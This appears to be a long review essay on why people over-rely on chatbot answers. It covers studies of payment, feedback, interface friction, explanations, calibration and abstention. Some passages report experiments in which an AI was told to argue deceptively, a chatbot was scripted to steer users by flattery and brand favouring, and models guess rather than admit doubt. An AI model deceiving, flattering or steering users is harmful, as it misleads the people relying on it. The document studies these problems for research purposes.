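The confidence ratings help to explain why so few people declined to answer even when a mistake cost them money. With 10 cents to win or lose on each question, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who felt 74% sure had a good reason to answer. But that confidence was too high. Based on the figures for Study 3, the average participant with money at stake lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, while anyone who left all six blank would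 have lost nothing.

The results for unsolicited advice matter because search engines now put AI summaries above their links. In Study 4, people given advice they hadn't asked for declined about as rarely as people who could choose whether to ask. They got the advice without any effort, so wanting to save effort can't explain why they looked at it, though it may explain why they didn't question it.

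Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. I think this goes too far, because participants never learned that it was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films four times in five should use its answer rather than leave a blank. That expectation isn't absurd, because when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they can't yet separate trust from other causes, such as the fluency of the answer, and that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

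### What the money changed

Payment made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. In Study 4, where everyone saw the advice, the share doubled from 7% to 14%, so people must have been overriding it more often. Money didn't improve the answers of people without AI in either study. This suggests that paid participants weren't looking the answers up elsewhere, although the researchers didn't record whether they did.

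Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline questions more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They did not detect such a weakening. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. But even paid participants with AI declined only 8% of questions, far below the 32% for unpaid participants without AI.

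It is hard to explain by trust alone why people asked the AI for advice less often when money was at stake. If they thought it knew more about films than they did, money should have made them ask more often, since asking took only a click. Perhaps they already had doubts about the AI but hadn't bothered to act on them when nothing was at stake, as the inattention account would suggest. Or the payment rule may have made them suspect a trap or wonder whether using the AI counted as cheating.

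Payment can also work on people who are neither inattentive nor biased. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who knows how accurate the AI is and how well they would do alone. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *h* the chance that the person would be right without it, *E* the cost of the effort, *G* the reward for a correct answer and *B* the penalty for a wrong one. This person should follow the AI whenever

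*a* ≥ *h* − *E* / (*G* + *B*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents, and the person would pay 4 cents to avoid the effort of working it out. The last term is then 4 / 20, or 20 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should follow any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. If the reward and penalty both double, the AI has to be right at least 70% of the time. Higher stakes therefore reduce reliance on a mediocre AI even in someone who knows exactly how accurate it is.

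Holstein and colleagues propose to cancel this effect with a bonus for getting the answer right without the AI. In their model, the bonus should be *E* / *h*, or 5 cents in the example. They tested bonuses on 180 people who were asked to identify objects in 30 distorted images. One group got 6 pence for each correct answer. Another got 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved it themselves. A third got 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI was unsure. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results. With the flat bonus, people began to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy.

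*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance among human raters who had AI assistance or significantly raise their overall accuracy, though it seemed to help them on harder items. A bonus can only improve people's performance if they know how to do better, as Kunda noted about people who want to be accurate but lack a good method.

### Feedback without money

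When Shaw and Nave gave participants both a bonus and feedback, the share of wrong answers that participants overrode rose from 20% to 42%. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, while Jones and colleagues studied feedback without paying for accuracy.

Their participants, all students, answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to argue for whichever answer they had assigned and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record mattered.

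In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The adviser then persuaded 95% of those it had always helped, 80% of those it had helped half the time and 61% of those it had always misled. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how many it persuaded (90%, 88% and 89%, respectively).

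In these experiments, the researchers chose a fifth question that the student was very unsure about. The third experiment, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students talked to it, and the other half saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

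| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

As the reasoned trust account predicts, people adjusted their reliance only when they had evidence about the source. The inattention account predicts little change unless feedback makes people think harder about each answer, and there is some evidence that feedback didn't do this. In the first experiment, students who received feedback still accepted 82% of the adviser's false answers on the last question and 76% of its true ones. They had learned how far to trust the adviser, but had not become better at judging its arguments. However, they knew little about the questions, so more thought might not have helped.

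Inattention remains a possible explanation. Across the experiments, people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. Some students in the first experiment were also slow to use what they had learned. The adviser had been wrong all four times. With only two possible answers, the students could have done well by choosing the opposite of its advice, but most still followed it.

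Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of the students who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Its good record led students to trust it more, so its first error misled more of them. Users of an accurate chatbot are in a similar position, though ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead them.

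### Why the success of payment doesn't settle the dispute

Paying people for correct answers reduces errors, which is consistent with every account. Payment gives inattentive and trusting users more reason to check, and it gives biased users a reason to prefer the truth to the answer they like.

In four experiments reported in 2023, Steve Rathje and colleagues paid some of their 3,364 American participants up to a dollar for correctly judging political headlines as true or false. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, they believed 38% of these headlines without payment and 52% with it. Rathje and colleagues argue that a dollar couldn't have changed people's answers if partisans merely knew different things, so part of the bias must come from motive.

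The argument counts against a pure difference in knowledge as the explanation, but not against inattention. Someone who is barely thinking may reject an unwelcome headline because it doesn't fit what they already believe, then look again when there is money in it. Paid participants did spend slightly longer on each headline. The film questions support this too, because payment improved answers about details such as the colour of a turtle, in which nobody's party or group had a stake.

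Rathje and colleagues also paid some people to predict which headlines their own party would like. People paid for both this and accuracy were worse at telling true headlines from false than people paid only for accuracy. This looks more like motive than inattention, since thinking about their allies seems to have made people less concerned with the truth. But having two tasks could also have hurt their performance without changing what they wanted to believe.

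Holding people accountable raises the same problem, because it can make them both think harder and care more about the truth. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less on a machine when they were accountable for accuracy. An employee who has to defend a chatbot's figures to an auditor has both reasons to be careful. Changing the audience could be more revealing. Someone who must explain an answer to members of their own party has just as much reason to think, but may gain more by agreeing with them. If people accountable to their party accepted more wrong answers that favoured it than people accountable to a neutral expert did, motive would be the likelier cause.

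### A pattern that would separate the accounts

A better experiment would give people right and wrong chatbot answers to political questions, some favouring their side and some not, and pay a random half of the participants for accuracy. Researchers would learn little from the overall improvement and more from how payment changes people's responses to each kind of answer. The follow rates in this table are invented to show what each account predicts.

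| | No payment | Payment, if inattention is the cause | Payment, if motive is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, favours user's side | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Wrong answer, favours other side | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Right answer, favours user's side | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right answer, favours other side | 70% | 70% | 85% |

If inattention is the cause, users paid for accuracy catch more errors whichever side the errors favour, and the 20-point gap between the sides remains. If motive is the cause, the gap shrinks, because paid users stop judging their own side's answers more leniently and start accepting unwelcome answers that are correct. The results for headlines look more like the last column, except that payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. If chatbot users behaved the same way, paying them would mainly stop them from rejecting correct answers and would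 do little to reduce uncritical acceptance.

A shrinking gap still wouldn't prove motivated reasoning, since people who think harder may also rely less on their first impressions. The experiment would therefore need another group that has to spend time on each answer but isn't paid for accuracy. If the extra time alone closes the gap, inattention is the better explanation. Motivated reasoning is the better explanation if both groups spend equally long on the answers and only payment closes the gap.

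To test for misplaced trust, researchers could also tell some unpaid participants how often the chatbot has been right on similar questions. If misplaced trust is the cause, their follow rates should change about as much for welcome answers as for unwelcome ones.

None of the chatbot experiments has this design. Shaw and Nave's puzzles and the film questions had no political content. In Manghi's study of political news, everyone could earn money for accuracy, so there was no unpaid group for comparison.

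## Friction: making users think before they accept

Ordinary users aren't paid to reject a chatbot's mistakes, and they rarely find out straight away which answers were wrong. Designers who want them to think harder can instead add a cognitive forcing function to the interface, a step that makes users think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses in which they reconsider a case before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, citing evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their own biases does.

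### What the user sees

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out. Normally the answer appears at once. Designers have tried at least six ways of adding friction:

| Design | What the tenant sees |
|---|---|
| Answering first | The chatbot asks how much notice she thinks she owes. It shows its own answer once she has replied, and she can then change hers. |
| Delay | A message that the chatbot is working stays on the screen for 30 seconds. |
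| Answer on request | She sees her lease and a button that reveals the chatbot's answer. |
| Partial answer | The chatbot points to the clause that matters and leaves her to work out the date. |
| Question | The chatbot asks whether her lease has a fixed term, and what that would mean for the notice period. |
| Examining assumptions | The answer appears, but before she can use it she has to name something it takes for granted, such as a lease that runs month to month. |

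During a delay, she can think about the lease or just look out of the window. If she has to give her own answer first, she must commit to one, which helps if she can work it out but may hurt if she becomes attached to a bad guess.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that although withholding the answer at first pushes people to consider other options, the system still explains only the option it recommends. If the tenant guesses two months and the chatbot answers one, she learns the case for one month but not for two.

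### Swapping the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues tested having people answer before they saw an AI's suggestion, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and showing it only on request. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested a swap and estimated how much carbohydrate it would save and how closely the flavours matched. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

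The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they picked the AI's wrong one.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI's suggestion with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, friction more than tripled the share of correct choices. People still did far worse on those meals than people with no AI. The bad advice had lowered the share of correct choices by 41 points, and friction restored 19 of them. The three friction designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one to use.

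Overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without friction and 67% with it. Friction seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. But they became better at telling the two apart. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 percentage points to 19.

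Whether friction improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. On these figures, it raises accuracy by 19 points when a suggestion is wrong and lowers it by 5 when a suggestion is right, so it helps overall only if more than about 21% of suggestions are wrong. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could easily be smaller. But if a chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time, even a 1-point loss on its right answers would cancel the gain.

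Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though both differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least overall.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. Friction cut the share of wrong suggestions accepted from 77% to 57% among people who scored high. Among people who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. When the AI got a meal wrong, the share who found the best possible swap rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Again, only the high group's change was statistically reliable. They worry that friction could widen the gap between people with high and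 low need for cognition.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The two groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient to remove (21 and 17 points). Oddly, people who enjoy thinking accepted more wrong suggestions to begin with. This is partly because the other group made more mistakes of its own, choosing ingredients that were neither correct nor suggested by the AI. People who enjoy thinking also became less satisfied with the system, as their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use it from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other group's ratings barely changed.

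### Explanations and the cost of checking

Friction adds effort to accepting an answer. Designers can also make answers easier to check. Explanations were supposed to do this, but in many experiments they failed, and people seemed to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler reason for the failures. Checking the explanation often took about as much work as doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took as much effort as reading the passage. If both are tiresome, some people will do neither and accept the answer.

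Five experiments with 731 people used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

Showing people the route made no reliable difference on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the exit alone was hard but following a drawn line was not, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Their overall accuracy also rose, whereas adding friction had not improved accuracy with the meals. So an explanation helped only when it made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

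Results with other versions of the route support this. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, they accepted none, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the pay for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced errors. In the last experiment, 76 people assigned the explanations a money value, which was higher when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

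A drawn route makes checking easier and more likely to catch an error, so under the rule for when checking is worth the effort, people should check more. People responded much as the rule predicts, which suggests that many of those who accept wrong answers are saving effort and would check if it were easy.

But anyone who looks can see an error in a maze. A chatbot's false explanation usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so it is more like the written directions than the drawn line. The blue line is even harder to reproduce in a chatbot, because software can draw it only if it has already located the mistake.

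A chatbot's closest equivalent to a drawn route may be evidence shown next to its answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, a figure for the AI's certainty, and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of why the AI was uncertain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

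Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also had a written explanation used the documents less, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations rather than the evidence. Users may therefore rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking the answer, especially those who most need to check it.

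The distance to the source seems to matter too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time, and in the Pew browsing data the figure for AI summaries was 1%. However, Warren and colleagues' own experiment encouraged checking in a way that ordinary chatbots don't. In early trials, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. So they instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict, which let people know that the AI might be wrong, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

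### Plans, partial answers and a barking dog

Chatbots now write long drafts and plans as well as short answers, which gives users much more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing functions for checking such work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, the AI wrote a plan and then a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

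After a first look, one group picked a step in the plan and named an assumption behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Then everyone judged again how ready the work was.

Naming an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Adding the what-if exercise to it brought no clear benefit and may have done harm, yet participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. In the meal experiment, too, how much people liked a design was a poor guide to how well it protected them. Designers who choose between prompts by asking users which they prefer may well pick the wrong one.

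Partial answers have had more modest success. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that partial solutions made people rely less on wrong answers than no explanation did, but that complete solutions worked better still. This fits the path task, where people can add up the length of a path if they see all of it but have more work to do if they see only half.

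Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI framed its assessment of an argument as a question. People judged the argument's logic better in this case than when the AI explained its assessment or gave no feedback.

Friction failed most clearly in a study of psychiatric decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing functions on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, and the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition. This is a bad result for friction because the stakes are high and a hospital could require the extra step.

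Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested friction in an ongoing conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten scripted points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation, and an animated dog barked when that AI detected steering. One group could dismiss the warning with a click, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

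| | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Half of the people who saw no warning chose a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating, compared with 13% of those who saw a warning they could dismiss. That difference was reliable, but the group whose warning required a written reply did not differ reliably from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either warning.

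Participants could type anything in reply, even a single letter. They also learned from the warning that something might be wrong at that moment, which would help a trusting user as much as an inattentive one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that timely information helps than that friction does.

### From inattention to friction

The case for friction starts from the inattention account, but it needs more than that account to be true:

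1. People adopt wrong answers because they don't think about them.
2. An extra step makes them think, and they can't simply click through it.
3. They use the extra thought to check the answer, and don't use it to defend an answer they like.
4. They know enough, or have the means, to find the error.
5. The errors they catch are worth more than the time they lose and the right answers they reject.

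The first premise holds for some users on some tasks. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode twice as many wrong answers when they had a bonus and feedback. But friction might also work on people who have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest viewing forcing functions as a change in what users give up by checking. A user who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses little by spending that time on the problem.

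There is little evidence for the second premise, because these experiments mostly recorded people's decisions and ratings rather than their thinking. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the task as no more difficult with friction than without it (2.84 against 2.86), and naming an assumption didn't add to the mental load in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the steps redirected people's effort without increasing it. Or they may have worked in some other way, since people who answer first can compare their own answer with the AI's, and those who never click the button don't see its mistake.

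The fourth premise limits how much friction can help. Without the AI, people identified the right ingredient in only about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so more thought alone was unlikely to raise that share much. The participants in the psychiatric study may have had even less knowledge to draw on, if they had no independent way of telling which patients were dangerous. Likewise, a pause does little for the tenant unless she has the lease in front of her.

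### Checking or defending

The third premise matters most for political questions, and the friction experiments described here don't test it. None of them planted errors that favoured a participant's political side. Ghosh and colleagues included a persuasive essay on a policy issue, but it was one of their two tasks without an error. Warren and colleagues took their claims from sites such as Snopes and Full Fact, which often cover politics. They varied the explanations and the AI's certainty and correctness, but not which political side a claim favoured.

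Indirect evidence is mixed. Research on headlines suggests that people mostly use extra thought to check what they read, since more reflective people were generally better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when a headline suited their own side. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT's politics made people argue with the chatbot more and change their minds less. The warnings, however, gave people something to argue against, which a plain delay wouldn't do.

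Answering first poses a particular risk because it gives users a view of their own to protect. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study, participants always answered first. They often switched when the AI disagreed, but grew more confident when it agreed. So a user who guesses wrong and then gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot may complete the extra step and become more confident in the error.

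A sycophantic chatbot makes this worse, because if the user types her guess into the chat, the model may agree with it. The software should generate the answer before the model sees the guess, then hide the answer until the user has guessed.

Professionals also judge an AI's advice against their own opinion. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) more readily when these matched their own judgment. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed. Experts often have good reason to be sceptical, so this doesn't show motivated reasoning. The finding does mean that making people form an opinion before they see the AI's advice will protect them only to the extent that their opinion is sound. De Brito Duarte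 and Campos likewise warn in their review, *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that forcing functions may ease some biases and worsen others.

If people use extra thought to defend their side, friction should make them reject more answers that favour the other side, including correct ones, but have little effect on how often they accept wrong answers that favour their own. Researchers could easily mistake this for success, because users would catch more of the errors that favour the other side and so follow fewer wrong answers on average. Researchers would see the problem only if they counted errors that favour the user's side separately from errors that favour the other side.

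Designers could also use friction to counter one-sided thinking. They could require users to rule out an alternative before accepting an answer, which is an established forcing function in medicine. Or the software could recommend nothing and present the evidence for and against each possible answer, an approach that Warren and colleagues call "evaluative AI". A partisan would then at least see the other side's case. She might still spend her time looking for flaws in it, as Kunda's account of directional goals predicts.

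### Habituation

The experiments were short. Participants did five tasks for Ghosh and colleagues, and had two conversations with a total of 28 chatbot replies for Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would face the extra step about 600 times a month, and it might not work as well the last time as the first.

Research on computer security gives reason for doubt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a long-running study that used brain scans and eye tracking and found that people gradually tuned out repeated security warnings. Changing how the warnings looked slowed this decline in attention. People were also more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted them in the middle of a task than the same warning at a quieter moment. This could be a problem for forcing functions, which interrupt users by design.

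More forceful designs have had some success, at least at first. In another experiment they cite, the interface temporarily blocked a risky action, and people became two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But constant prompting can lead to "alert fatigue" among doctors. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles people give language models in decisions, also mentions findings that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

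False alarms probably make people tune out the warnings sooner. In the two groups that saw the warnings, the dog barked about four times per person when the chatbot wasn't scripted to steer them. A few of those alarms may have been justified, because the chatbot sometimes steered people without being told to, but human coders found this in only 2% of the replies meant to be neutral.

### Lost time and lost users

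Even a step that keeps working may not be worth the wait. In the meal experiment, friction stopped people from accepting about 16 of every 100 wrong suggestions. Suppose a 30-second delay does the same for a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. It would prevent one mistake in every 125 answers (1 / (0.05 × 0.16)), which adds up to just over an hour of waiting. That is reasonable for drug doses but far too long for recipes. If 20% of answers are wrong, the wait falls to about 16 minutes for each mistake prevented. Neither figure accounts for the right answers that users reject.

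Participants in these experiments also couldn't switch to another system. Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist systems with friction, and to adopt them less than systems that simply explain their suggestions. Chatbot users can open a competitor's app within seconds. Friction does less good if they switch to an equally accurate chatbot, and can do harm if they switch to a worse one. Suppose friction cuts the wrong answers people accept by a quarter, as it did with the meals, but a fifth of users leave for a chatbot that is wrong twice as often. Users as a whole would then accept as many wrong answers as they did before.

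Hospitals and employers can add the step more easily, because they can build it into software that staff have to use. Even then, a hurried employee can ask the chatbot on her phone. Consumer companies have little reason to add the step before their competitors do, since they would lose users and much of the benefit would go to people affected by the mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, based on the AI's uncertainty and how much the user likes to think. This could eliminate most of the waiting. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and the software can pick out a fifth of its answers that contain four fifths of its errors. One in five of those answers is wrong, so delaying only those answers adds about 16 minutes of waiting per mistake prevented instead of an hour, and the user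 has to wait a fifth as often.

Users might then take the absence of a delay as a sign that an answer is safe. In this example they would usually be right, because only about 1% of the answers shown without a delay are wrong, but they would be even less likely to catch those errors. Choosing which answers to delay also requires something, most likely the model itself, to identify the doubtful ones.

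## Training models to admit doubt and to disagree

An interface can slow users down at doubtful answers only if it has a way to identify them, most likely from the model's own confidence. Companies can also train a model to say when its confidence is low, or to abstain, meaning decline to answer. Stating doubt mainly corrects misplaced trust, because it shows users how reliable the chatbot is on the question they asked. It helps inattentive users only if they notice it, whereas abstaining works even when they are not paying attention, because they have no answer to accept.

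Training models to admit doubt and to disagree does little about motivated acceptance. A partisan can ignore a model's doubt about an answer they like and use its doubt as a reason to reject one they dislike. Training can at least make a model less likely to give people false answers they want to believe, by reducing its sycophancy and political slant.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. A calibrated model is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% sure, and about 30% of the time when it is 30% sure.

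Suppose a calibrated model answers all 100 questions it is given, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 30% confidence. It gets 76 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 right, so 18% of its answers are wrong. A user can check an answer in three minutes, and checking catches 80% of errors. If the model shows no sign of doubt, she should check an answer only if an error would waste more than about 21 minutes of her time. If it marks the 20 doubtful answers, she should check those whenever an error would waste more than about 5 minutes, and the rest only when it would waste more than 75.

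A calibrated model doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to check. If it gets 82% of its answers right, it could report 82% confidence in every one and still be calibrated.

### Why models guess

Models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Birthdays, unlike grammar, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

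A model's confidence can still be informative after it learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. At that stage, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the replies they prefer.

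Later training could teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The table shows how the model in the example would score under different rules.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 1 point | Score if errors cost 3 points |
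|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 64 | 28 |
| Declines the 20 doubtful questions | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76 | 72 | 64 |

A company that picks the model with the highest accuracy will pick the one that guesses when unsure. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a correct answer earns 1 and declining to answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

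Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce guessing on 4,326 obscure factual questions. The model answered each question twice, compared the answers and declined to respond if they disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same trade-off, so all four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

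They therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. With the penalty stated, the two-answer method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But the models remained badly overconfident. When each error lost 3 points, all four scored below zero with their ordinary single answers, so they would have done better to decline every question.

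Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how much to penalize a wrong answer. The developer has to choose the penalty for them, and a confidence threshold that suits a pharmacist will be too strict for someone doing a pub quiz.

### Two recent models compared

By autumn 2026, at least one prominent test penalised wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

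A user who accepted every definite answer from these models would therefore have been wrong about 24% of the time with Claude and 7% with Gemini. But the Gemini user would have gone without a full answer to more than a third of the questions. The test leaves out questions that models now answer easily, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it didn't get right, not out of all its answers. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and got the other 10 wrong would have a rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

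Models can also abstain too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

### What users make of doubt

Users tend to read a plain statement as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, so they may overestimate the confidence of a model that never hedges. Hedging can correct this. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Nahar and colleagues describe, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Less reliance is an improvement only if people mostly stop relying on wrong answers, and a hedge on every reply would lower reliance on right answers too.

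Some ways of showing a model's uncertainty backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying it. Marks on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, though they didn't agree with the AI more. Perhaps people treated the marks as a substitute for checking the answer themselves. This could be a sensible way to save time if the marks were accurate, but otherwise people would be trusting the marks too much.

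In a study by Nahar and colleagues, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least with refusals to answer. The 599 participants saw a series of 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some replies were correct, some contained deliberate errors and, depending on the group, some were refusals, with or without a reason such as conflicting information. Participants did notice a difference in quality, rating the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

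Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare. People with a high need for closure, who dislike ambiguity, had a lower opinion of systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so the users who might benefit most from abstention may also resent it most.

These ratings were for answers to questions that researchers had supplied. Someone who has just lost money because of a chatbot's wrong answer might be more grateful for a refusal. But companies also learn from ratings, and in these ones an honest "I don't know" scored lower than a wrong answer that users half suspected was wrong.

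### When an adviser skips some questions

If a chatbot declines doubtful questions, users might assume that it must be right whenever it does answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to later advice. The 455 participants made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. About half had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave them no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The others got advice every time. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

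| | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who took the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who took the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

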